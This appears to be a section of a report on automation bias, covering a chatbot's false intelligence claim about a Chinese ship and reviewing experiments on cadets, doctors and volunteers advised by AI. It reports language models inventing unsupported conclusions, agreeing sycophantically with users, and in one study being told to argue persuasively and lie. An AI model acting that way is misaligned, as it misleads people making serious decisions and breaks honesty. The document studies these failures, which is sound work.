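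### Where someone could have caught the error

The analyst was best placed to catch the error because they had both the manifest information and the chatbot's answer. If the manifest plainly listed ordinary goods, comparing the two might have been enough. If the answer drew on an intercepted message, the analyst would have needed to read the message to see whether it mentioned nuclear components. It is not known whether the chatbot listed its sources.

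Writing the report gave the analyst a second chance to catch the error. An analyst who drafts by hand has to decide what supports each sentence, and may notice that nothing does. Using AI to format the report removed much of that work. Rewriting can also strengthen a claim. An answer that the cargo was "consistent with" nuclear use can easily become a statement that the ship "is carrying" nuclear components. Nobody has reported whether this happened here.

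A reviewer could have stopped the report before it circulated, but none of the published accounts mentions a reviewer. The report would have looked like any other, so to find the fault, a reviewer would have had to ask for the underlying intelligence or ask how the analyst had used the chatbot. According to Schuler, CNN found that AI systems and safety procedures vary across military and intelligence organisations, with no single standard for verifying what the systems produce.

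The commanders and planners who received the report saw the same document, but they probably had less time and knew less about the sources. They still had a strong reason to question it, because the report made an extraordinary claim and boarding a Chinese ship is a serious step. They could have asked another agency with its own sources what it knew about the cargo.

Officials did eventually check the report and find the error, but as Keating notes, CNN's article does not explain how. Something in the text may have looked wrong, which would suggest that earlier readers were careless, since they could have noticed it too. Or someone may have telephoned the analyst, and the report itself may not have contained enough information for readers to spot the error.

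Without that check, US forces would have discovered the mistake only after boarding the Chinese ship and opening its cargo.

The check may have happened only because the stakes were so high. A false report that a ship was carrying spare engine parts would not have led anyone to launch aircraft, and it might have stayed in a database where another analyst or chatbot could draw on it. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, but they gave no public count. The errors that become public are probably the dramatic ones, so they are a poor guide to how often such errors occur.

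### How a standard format conceals a guess

Intelligence reports have a standard format so that busy readers can find what they need. Over time, readers also come to take the format as a sign that a trained person gathered the evidence, compared it and chose the wording with care. This has usually been a fair assumption, because producing such a document took that kind of work. A language model can now produce one in seconds, even if no one has done that work.

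In a chat window, the analyst can see that the answer came from a model and which question prompted it. The report may omit both facts, and it may also fail to separate evidence from inference. Suppose that an intercept gives the ship's position, a public website links its owner to an engineering firm, and the model infers a nuclear cargo. A report that attributes the conclusion to "signals intelligence and open sources" would be accurate about the inputs, but readers would probably think that the sources had mentioned nuclear components. They might even think that the two sources confirm each other, although neither supports the claim alone and the link between them is the model's guess.

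This leaves readers unable to direct their scepticism where it is needed. Suppose that 100 reports reach a headquarters. In 95 of them an analyst reached the conclusion, and 5 per cent of those conclusions are wrong. The other five contain a model's unchecked conclusion, and half of those are wrong. About seven of the 100 reports are then wrong, so an officer who trusts the format will be right 93 per cent of the time and have little reason to change habits. Now suppose the officer has time to trace the sources of five reports:

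| | Reports the officer checks | Errors found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Model conclusions are marked | The five from the model | 2.5 |
| Model conclusions are unmarked | Any five, at random | About 0.4 |

An officer who knows where to look finds about seven times as many errors as one who spends the same effort checking at random. Real officers do not check at random and would look first at reports that might lead to a boarding or a strike. But they would then be checking late, as happened with the ship.

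A general label such as "produced with AI assistance" would help less than the table implies. The analyst used AI for both the conclusion and the layout, and a reader could assume the label referred only to the layout. As more analysts use these tools, the label would appear on most reports and readers would learn to ignore it. A useful label would have to identify the sentence that came from a model and the documents it drew on, as displays that keep sources visible are meant to do.

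### Knowing that a machine is involved

Keating contrasts the incident with the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 saw a computerised early-warning system report an American missile launch. Petrov judged the alarm false and did not pass it on to his superiors. He knew the warning came from a computer, so he could question whether the computer was wrong. If the warning had reached him as a colleague's written assessment, he would have had to doubt the colleague instead.

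People may fail to question a machine even when they know they are using one, as the Patriot shootdowns showed, but an army can at least train them to question it. Such training would have been little use to the commanders who read the ship report, because they had no reason to think the training applied.

Keating calls the ship incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That is a reasonable description of the analyst, who committed an error of commission by passing on a wrong answer, apparently without checking it. Under Jovchevski and colleagues' stricter definition, it also matters whether contrary evidence was available to the analyst. It probably was, if the analyst could open the manifest or the intercepts, but that depends on what they contained.

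The label "automation bias" fits the commanders less well. They relied on the chatbot more than its accuracy warranted, but they did not know it had been used. They trusted the analyst, the analyst's command and the familiar form of the document. A general warning about AI would have helped only if it had led them to ask how every important report was made.

Governments have mostly focused on keeping people in charge of the final decision. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that this consensus overshadows a less understood problem: AI elsewhere in the command system may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. A similar problem arose in the ship incident, although it was not a nuclear launch decision. People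 made every decision, but a chatbot's wrong answer had shaped what they believed.

### Careless analysts before AI

Analysts passed on bad information long before language models existed, and a competent one would have checked this answer, so one could argue that the chatbot is incidental. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who directs the Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, agrees that the problem predates AI. "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers," she told Keating. Such officers do not explain how uncertain their information is, or even ask where it came from.

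Schneider replies that AI makes this failing worse because it becomes "so much easier to be confident in the assessment" and much harder to see where the data came from. The second point seems stronger. A careless analyst who repeats a rumour has usually heard it somewhere, so a colleague can trace it back. The outdated record behind the Minab strike was at least in a known database. If a chatbot invents a connection between two genuine documents, there may be no source to trace, and both documents will look sound to anyone who checks them.

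Her point about confidence has some experimental support. Defense One reports that Wharton researchers found that people spent less and less time scrutinising a language model's answers, and sometimes relied on its judgment even when they knew it was wrong. Still, Schneider was commenting on a press report and had no inside knowledge of this analyst. The best way to test her claim that AI makes bad practice worse would be to compare the error rates of reports written with and without it, but no such comparison is public.

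The objection is persuasive when applied to remedies. If the analyst skipped a check that every intelligence officer should make, enforcing the old rules might have prevented the incident without a better chatbot. But those rules were written when polished reports took a long time to produce. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the US military "AI-first", which includes turning intelligence into military capabilities faster. An analyst who can produce several times as many reports in a day will have less time to check each one, unless superiors set that time aside.

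### The official response

Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions, and neither appears to have given a public account since. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), the Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote within days to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. They asked both to give inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, unrestricted access to investigate this incident and the Minab strike. They also expressed concern about how far the agencies had prioritised accelerating AI.

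Their letter does not confirm CNN's account. It cites a public report and refers only to "potential AI-hallucination", and the senators released no new details. The letter also says Special Operations Command Pacific circulated the false intelligence, while CNN places the analyst at Special Operations Command and reports that the Pacific command supplied the information. An investigation would need to determine which headquarters was responsible for reviewing the report. If the chatbot's logs survive, they could also show what the analyst asked, which sources the model used and whether its first answer was as certain as the report commanders read.

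## Experiments measuring automation bias in future officers

Nobody knows what the analyst in the ship incident would have concluded without the chatbot. Most of the combat cases have the same problem, because no one recorded the crew's own judgment before they saw the machine's output. In an experiment, researchers can record people's initial answers, show them advice known to be right or wrong, and see who changes their answer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, did this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, then gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets, who were training to become US Army officers. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as comparable members of the public, but it is uncertain whether their military education was the reason.

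### One trial, from first answer to final answer

Participants have to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belongs to their own country's military or to an adversary's. A guide shows three features that tell the two apart: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Everyone starts with five practice rounds, which have clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback. Ten trials follow, five easier and five harder. Each one runs like this:

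1. A partly obscured aircraft appears, and the participant has 7 or 10 seconds to call it friendly or enemy.
2. A new screen gives a teammate's advice, for example that an AI algorithm has identified the aircraft as an enemy. It also describes the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for these conditions or as still in testing and training.
3. The screen reminds the participant of their first answer and asks for a final one, which can be the same or different.

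The adviser could be a human analyst or an algorithm, described as well tested or still in testing, and right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. In a ninth condition, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood. The researchers assigned the conditions at random, so the advice was right about half the time whether the adviser was described as well tested or not.

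Participants answer before they see the advice, so the researchers can tell whether it changed their minds. Many real tasks are harder because people see the advice first. A Patriot crew using automatic identification, for example, saw the computer's label before forming its own view. People who have already committed to an answer are probably harder to sway, so the experiment may understate automation bias in such systems.

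### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 people in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. They scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1 by combining quiz answers, general familiarity with AI, and experience with programming and AI products. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to judge it about right. This would be a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

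The share of trials in which people changed their answer after AI advice did rise and then fall:

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

These figures count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Someone who changes more often may be correcting more mistakes, so the curve shows reliance but not necessarily over-reliance. Another result is better evidence that knowledge of AI improves judgment. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the relevant changes were improvements for those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with a lot.

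It is also unclear how much people must learn before they rely on AI less. In the published equation, reliance peaks at a score of about 0.42, but three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31. By that equation, most people would rely on AI more as they learned more. The unadjusted averages peak near 0.2, which fits the theory better. Few people scored near the top of the scale, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The 16 per cent figure seems to be the equation's prediction for a perfect score, which nobody achieved. At the highest score in the summary data, 0.86, the equation gives about 19 per cent, almost the same as for people with no background.

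### How often cadets followed wrong advice

The West Point cadets took part in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier trials with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

Cadets followed wrong advice in a reported 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public in 9.0 per cent. After adjustment for age, sex, practice score, and background and trust in AI, the estimated probability of following wrong advice was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. These estimates are about double the unadjusted figures mainly because the two calculations have different denominators, as adjustment does not usually double both numbers.

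Each cadet did five easier trials, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so one would expect about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 trials. The count of errors uses 516. The same sum for the public gives 1,560, and the count uses 1,592. These totals must therefore include trials in which the AI was right, when nobody could follow wrong advice. The adjusted figures use only the trials in which it was wrong. Halving the totals brings the two sets of figures together:

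| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Times participants followed wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| Share of all these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Share of wrong-advice trials, assuming half were wrong | About 18% | About 8% |
| Adjusted probability when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The larger figures are more useful because they describe what happens when the machine fails. Cadets who received wrong advice followed it about one time in twelve, compared with more than one in six for the public. The cadets' figure rests on only 20 errors, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent. That whole interval is still below the public's, which runs from 15.0 to 21.3 per cent, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

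Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials with a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent with one still in testing. It made almost no difference to them whether the adviser was an algorithm (6.5 per cent) or a human (6.1 per cent). The public hardly responded to either distinction. (The paper's summary tables give overall rates of changing answers about twice as high as those in its text, for both groups, and do not explain why.)

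The cadets gave more weight to advisers described as well tested, which Kahn and colleagues read as a sign of good calibration. Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible, but here the description was uninformative, because the advisers described as well tested were wrong as often as the others. An officer who responds the same way to a claim about a real system's testing depends on the accuracy of whoever wrote it.

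### Is rejecting good advice the commoner error?

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, far more often. Cadets did so in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. The researchers conclude that algorithm aversion was more common than automation bias, and that whatever protected cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

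The denominators also cast doubt on this. Correct advice appeared in only about half the trials, so rejecting it in 44.4 per cent of all trials would mean that cadets rejected it almost nine times in ten when it appeared. The researchers counted cadets as following the advice only if they switched to it. If a cadet correctly said "enemy" and the algorithm agreed, the cadet had no reason to switch, yet the trial seems to have counted as a rejection. The figures are hard to explain otherwise, because if all 229 rejections were real disagreements, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in at least 229 of about 258 trials, although they were right 77 per cent of the time in practice.

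A rough correction is possible by assuming that first answers were as accurate as in practice, which was 77 per cent for cadets and 52 per cent for the public:

| Estimated number of trials | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice contradicted a wrong first answer | 382 | 59 |
| Participant rejected that advice | About 300 | About 30 |
| Wrong advice contradicted a right first answer | 414 | 199 |
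| Participant followed that advice | 143 | 20 |

On these estimates, rejecting good advice was still the more common error, but by a much smaller margin. Cadets rejected good advice an estimated 30 times and accepted bad advice 20 times, whereas the published counts are 229 and 20. If the cadets' first answers were right 81 per cent of the time instead of 77, the two errors would be equally common. The groups also no longer look alike, since cadets rejected about half of the useful corrections and the public rejected about four fifths. The cadets may have been better at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice, which would be stronger evidence of calibrated reliance than the paper reports.

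The assumption is uncertain because the real trials had a time limit and partly hidden aircraft, while participants had had some practice by then. The researchers could settle this by publishing the results for trials in which the adviser and the participant disagreed.

Even a participant who did reject the algorithm's advice may not have distrusted algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the participant may simply have been confident in the first answer. They also cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, but the Navy's investigation does not support that interpretation.

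### Does military education explain the gap?

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and military technology, and made humans and machines its theme for the 2024–25 academic year. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this education probably helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), overstates the evidence, because the researchers did not train anyone or compare results from before and after training.

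The cadets' greater skill at the task is probably the most serious rival explanation. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers. A person who is guessing does no worse, on average, by accepting advice that is right half the time. They also see little evidence against the advice, even if the picture contains it, so their errors may reflect difficulty with the task more than excessive trust in a machine. Cadets could more often see that the advice was wrong.

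The researchers adjusted for practice scores, and the gap remained. But five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. Someone who guesses every time will get at least four right about 19 per cent of the time, and a capable person can easily have a bad run. The adjustment therefore removes only part of the difference in skill.

The dates are also a problem, because the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made conversational AI familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft does not require knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much. The first point is sound, but the study is about willingness to accept advice, not the ability to identify aircraft. Kahn and colleagues themselves theorize that this willingness changes as people learn about AI, so three years of exposure could matter.

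The cadets knew more about AI than the public, with an average background score of 0.41 against 0.25. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned the other way. Yet neither background nor trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice once the researchers controlled for other factors. According to the equation from the nine-country study, the average cadet's score of 0.41 would be close to the point where reliance on AI peaks, although the two studies calculate the score slightly differently. If education protected the cadets, it may have done so through something other than knowledge of AI, such as a habit of checking each feature before answering.

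The groups differed in other ways. The cadets all attended West Point, while the comparison group came from nine countries. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the comparison group. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 volunteered, for a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the course's points. Those who volunteered may have been unusually conscientious. West Point also selects its students, so the cadets may have been careful decision-makers before they arrived.

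Comparing new and final-year cadets would help to separate the effects of selection from those of education, and randomly assigning cadets to a course on AI advice would be a better test. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now", so even a proven benefit at West Point would not show that serving soldiers have the same benefit.

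### What the task leaves out

The experiment measured only errors of commission. In the condition without advice, participants could not revise their answer, so the results do not show whether the cadets would miss a threat because a system did not flag it.

The AI in these studies was also very simple. It gave a one-word identification and a sentence about its testing, and participants could not question it. This made it closer to a Patriot track label than to a language model, although Defense One describes the cadets as less likely to trust "a mistaken chatbot". Participants never had to judge a fluent argument or an invented source, and studying how officers would do so requires experiments with real language models. Participants could also check the advice against the picture in a few seconds, whereas checking an intelligence summary may take hours.

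### Studies of serving officers

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed much more senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the US military will draw its generals and admirals. Nearly 100 gave usable responses, according to his Modern War Institute article *Trust but Verify*. The full results are in Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*.

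Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the Army was using in a large war, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Nine features varied at random across the descriptions, including the technology's purpose, precision, independence from human control and effect on casualties. Researchers use this method, called a conjoint experiment, to estimate how much each feature affects trust while the others vary.

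With trust rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the highest level of civilian deaths lowered it by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, international regulation raised it by about 0.09 compared with none, and full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with shared control. Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes. Adoption of the technology by China or Russia had no clear effect on trust.

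Lushenko argues that these results contradict the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. The results show that senior officers have demanding standards for AI, but the officers were rating a description that told them how precise the technology was and how many civilians it had killed. An officer reading a recommendation in wartime would often know neither. Stated trust can also fail to predict behaviour. Skitka's students underestimated their monitoring aid and still followed its mistakes.

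In November 2023 Lushenko put the same questions to almost 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to the mission. This is a reason to be cautious about treating the West Point cadets as typical of young officers, although Lushenko measured attitudes and the West Point study measured behaviour.

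The largest recent study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), comes closer to real targeting. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI targeting aid, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports the main results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. This difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

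This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's advice to a person's, but weaker evidence that they rely on the machine the right amount. Suppose 60 per cent of recommendations from either source are sound, and officers approve 80 per cent of all recommendations from colleagues and 70 per cent of all recommendations from software. They would be warier of the software and still approve too many of its recommendations. Likewise, detail that makes people more willing to accept AI advice is an improvement only if it makes them more willing to accept sound advice in particular.

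The Israeli results also seem to conflict with +972 Magazine's report of hasty approvals for Lavender's targets, but both could be accurate. A volunteer considering a hypothetical strike for a research project has time to worry about civilians and no commander waiting for more targets. An officer with hundreds of names to approve may lack that time and have a commander waiting. Shereshevsky warns that a single study has clear limits and calls for research into the conditions that make people rely on AI more or less.

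## Experiments on people advised by language models

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 used real language models as advisers, unlike the West Point study. The models explained their answers, cited sources or argued back, and were sometimes wrong. The participants were doctors, students and paid volunteers, and none of the experiments tested intelligence analysts or military planners. Doctors are probably the closest substitute, because they also judge from incomplete reports in limited time. Wrong advice clearly made people's decisions worse. But in most of the trials that compared doctors with and without a model, those with one did better on average.

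### Doctors shown planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports the trial closest to a direct test of automation bias. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 and recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, alongside ordinary references. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

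Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those given flawed ones. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

These averages probably understate the effect of the wrong advice, because only half of the flawed group's cases contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the flawed group scored about 28 points lower on the cases with errors. Consulting the model was also optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants did, so the effect on doctors who read the wrong advice was probably larger still.

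Every doctor in this trial had access to the model, so its results cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. A slightly earlier trial of 58 doctors in Pakistan, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, allows a rough comparison. These doctors also had AI training and 75 minutes for up to six cases. Those with a language model scored 71.4 per cent, compared with 42.6 per cent for those with only conventional resources. Qazi's doctors scored far more than 42.6 per cent even when the model's advice contained errors in half of their cases. The cases in the two trials may have differed, but the comparison suggests that a seriously flawed aid can still help people who would do poorly alone.

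In that earlier trial, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a similar result from a 2024 trial. Fifty doctors scored about the same with a language model (76 per cent) as without one (74 per cent), although the model alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it. These doctors had good advice available but made little use of it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors working with it did not clearly beat the AI alone.

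### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each first answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites what it finds, and judged whether each citation supported the answer. Finally, they could keep or change their own answer. The researchers did not plant errors because the underlying model, Llama-4 Scout, already made enough mistakes.

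Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. What they did when they and the model disagreed depended heavily on the citations:

| | Doctor saw a supporting citation | Doctor saw none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right, doctor first wrong: doctor accepted the correction | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) | 110 of 171 (64%) |
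| Model wrong, doctor first right: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

In the formula for advice and accuracy, *u* was 0.64 and *o* was 0.35. If those rates stayed the same with a worse model, the advice would help as long as it was right more than about 57 per cent of the time. The published counts imply that CORA was right in about 87 per cent of the decisions, so the doctors would have scored higher by accepting every answer. Overall, they relied on the model too little, since they rejected 61 useful corrections and gave up 17 right answers when the model was wrong. They also gave up six right answers when the model was right.

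But the doctors relied on it too much when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, abandoning a correct answer in 15 of 23 such cases. That is a small sample, and the doctors themselves judged whether the citation supported the answer. A doctor already persuaded by the answer may have read the source generously, in which case the citation did not change the doctor's mind. Randomly attaching sound or misleading citations to the same answers would better test the effect of citations.

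The finding still matters for intelligence reports, where recording the source of each statement is an obvious safeguard. A careful reader can use a reference to discover that the source does not support a claim, but a reader who only glances at the source, or misreads it, may end up more convinced than if there had been no reference.

### Fluent reasons and long answers

Many people who warn about language models assume that fluent reasons make a wrong answer persuasive. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, cautions that analysts may give too much weight to AI assessments because they sound authoritative. The concern is reasonable, but the article presents it as a warning, not a measured result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also says it is plausible that fluency increases automation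 bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

The nearest test is one of four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Some participants discussed a reasoning question with a language model, while others saw only a line stating the assistant's answer. The conversations were substantially more persuasive, which shows that a model's arguments can add to the influence of its answer, at least among ordinary participants. However, the researchers had told the model to argue as persuasively as it could and allowed it to lie, so a model that gave wrong answers without those instructions might persuade fewer people. The comparison also does not separate the effect of fluent wording from that of the arguments' content.

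There is more direct evidence that people take long answers to be accurate, though it comes from old models. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

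The researchers also measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, participants had rated the right one as more likely to be correct about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The probabilities that the models computed internally favoured the right answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong that was missing from their text. Wording that matched the internal probabilities narrowed the gap.

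Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors. But most participants knew little about the topics. A specialist might learn more from a long answer, because a longer argument has more places where a mistake could show.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

An analyst can also decline to answer, and a radar operator can leave a track marked "unknown". Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do this when a model offers an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

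In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6 per cent of the time. A later experiment also measured confidence and accuracy, and paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer while charging them 10 cents for each wrong one:

| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly | Average confidence (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
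| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 30 |
| Wrong AI advice, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 76 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 38 |
| Wrong AI advice, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 74 |

Financial incentives made participants ask the AI less often and improved their accuracy, but they still rarely declined to answer. When the researchers reminded them of the stakes before every question, participants declined to answer 8 per cent of the time with AI and 41 per cent without it. AI advice reduced refusals just as much when it appeared unrequested.

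People who trust a model that is nearly always right will sensibly decline to answer less often. These results concern a model chosen because it was wrong, so they don't show whether AI usually makes people less accurate. They do show that people can give a wrong answer where they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know, and that admission is often more useful in an intelligence report.

### Agreement with the user

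Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), the Princeton study that Defense One applied to military users, tested how this could reinforce a first guess. The 557 participants were given the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked to find the rule. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". After each guess, GPT-5.1 supplied another sequence.

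If the model picks 8, 10, 12 to match the guess, the person learns nothing, because the sequence fits both rules. But a person who takes it for a random example will become more confident in the guess. Suppose, for simplicity, that sequences always rise and contain no number above 20. The broad rule then allows 120 sequences of three even numbers, and the narrow rule allows only the eight that go up in twos. Each of those eight is therefore 15 times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one. Someone who first thought the two rules equally likely should become about 94 per cent confident in the wrong one. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many users, such examples bring people no closer to the truth but make each user more confident, even one who is neither biased nor careless.

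Only 5.9 per cent of people who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who received random even numbers. People who used a version told to be enthusiastic and flattering did no worse, at 11.8 per cent. The choice of examples therefore seems to have mattered more than the tone.

A much broader experiment, reported in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), points the other way. About 1,500 Americans were given a selection of 30 tasks, including investing money, forecasting and estimating a tax bill. Participants stated their initial leaning, then either chatted with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o before deciding or decided without chatting. The chatbot raised 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who chatted moved away from their first leaning on average, and they became slightly more accurate on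 tasks that had a right answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 per cent expected the chatbot to push people further towards their first leaning. Making the chatbot more sycophantic cancelled most of the benefit but did not leave people more polarised than having no chatbot.

The two results are compatible. In the number puzzle, the model's examples were the only new evidence and usually fitted the user's guess. In the 30 tasks, more than a third of the arguments still opposed the user's leaning, and some were probably new to the user. The puzzle shows that a model's agreement can cause errors when it determines which evidence a person sees, but the claim that agreement usually distorts decisions looks wrong. An officer who asks a model for signs of an impending attack is in a situation more like the number puzzle, because fuel convoys and radio traffic may fit an exercise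 equally well.

A headquarters that chose a language model by user satisfaction could easily reject the more reliable one. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed one version of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, this version stayed accurate on 82 per cent of questions, against 60 per cent for the ordinary version. Two hundred people each discussed policy with one of the two versions. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one, and trusted it less. Which version they used made no clear difference to how often they changed their opinions.

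### Feedback, habit and loss of skill

Jones and colleagues also studied whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants had five short conversations with a model that had been always right, right half the time or always wrong in the first four. Some learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others did not. The share whom the model persuaded was:

| | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
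|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

People learned which of the two models to trust when they received feedback. Without it, they treated the models about equally, even though they were instructed to think critically and warned that the adviser might be wrong.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a similar benefit from feedback. They gave 1,372 people puzzles in which the intuitive answer is wrong, and a chatbot secretly programmed to give either correct answers or confident wrong ones. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), accuracy rose 25 points when participants consulted a correct chatbot and fell 15 points when it was wrong. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that a cash bonus with immediate feedback raised the share of faulty advice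 that participants rejected from 20 to 42 per cent. The bonus and feedback were introduced together, so their separate effects are unknown. In another experiment, a 30-second limit on each puzzle lowered overall accuracy, and participants continued to rely on the chatbot.

Repeated use may also make people check less, but these experiments do not show this. In Jones and colleagues' study, people relied heavily on the model from the start, and their reliance fell only when they saw it fail. Five conversations are too few to show the effect of months of mostly correct output, so the evidence on that still comes from older research on cockpits and other automated systems.

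Loss of skill is a separate problem, because someone who can no longer do a task cannot properly check a machine's work on it, however hard they try. Researchers have documented this loss among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies, according to Medical Economics. That software marks suspicious tissue on a video image, so the result may not apply to writing and analysis. One researcher told Defense One that language models can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them find rare exceptions, but this is so far a hypothesis.

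### What carries over to military work

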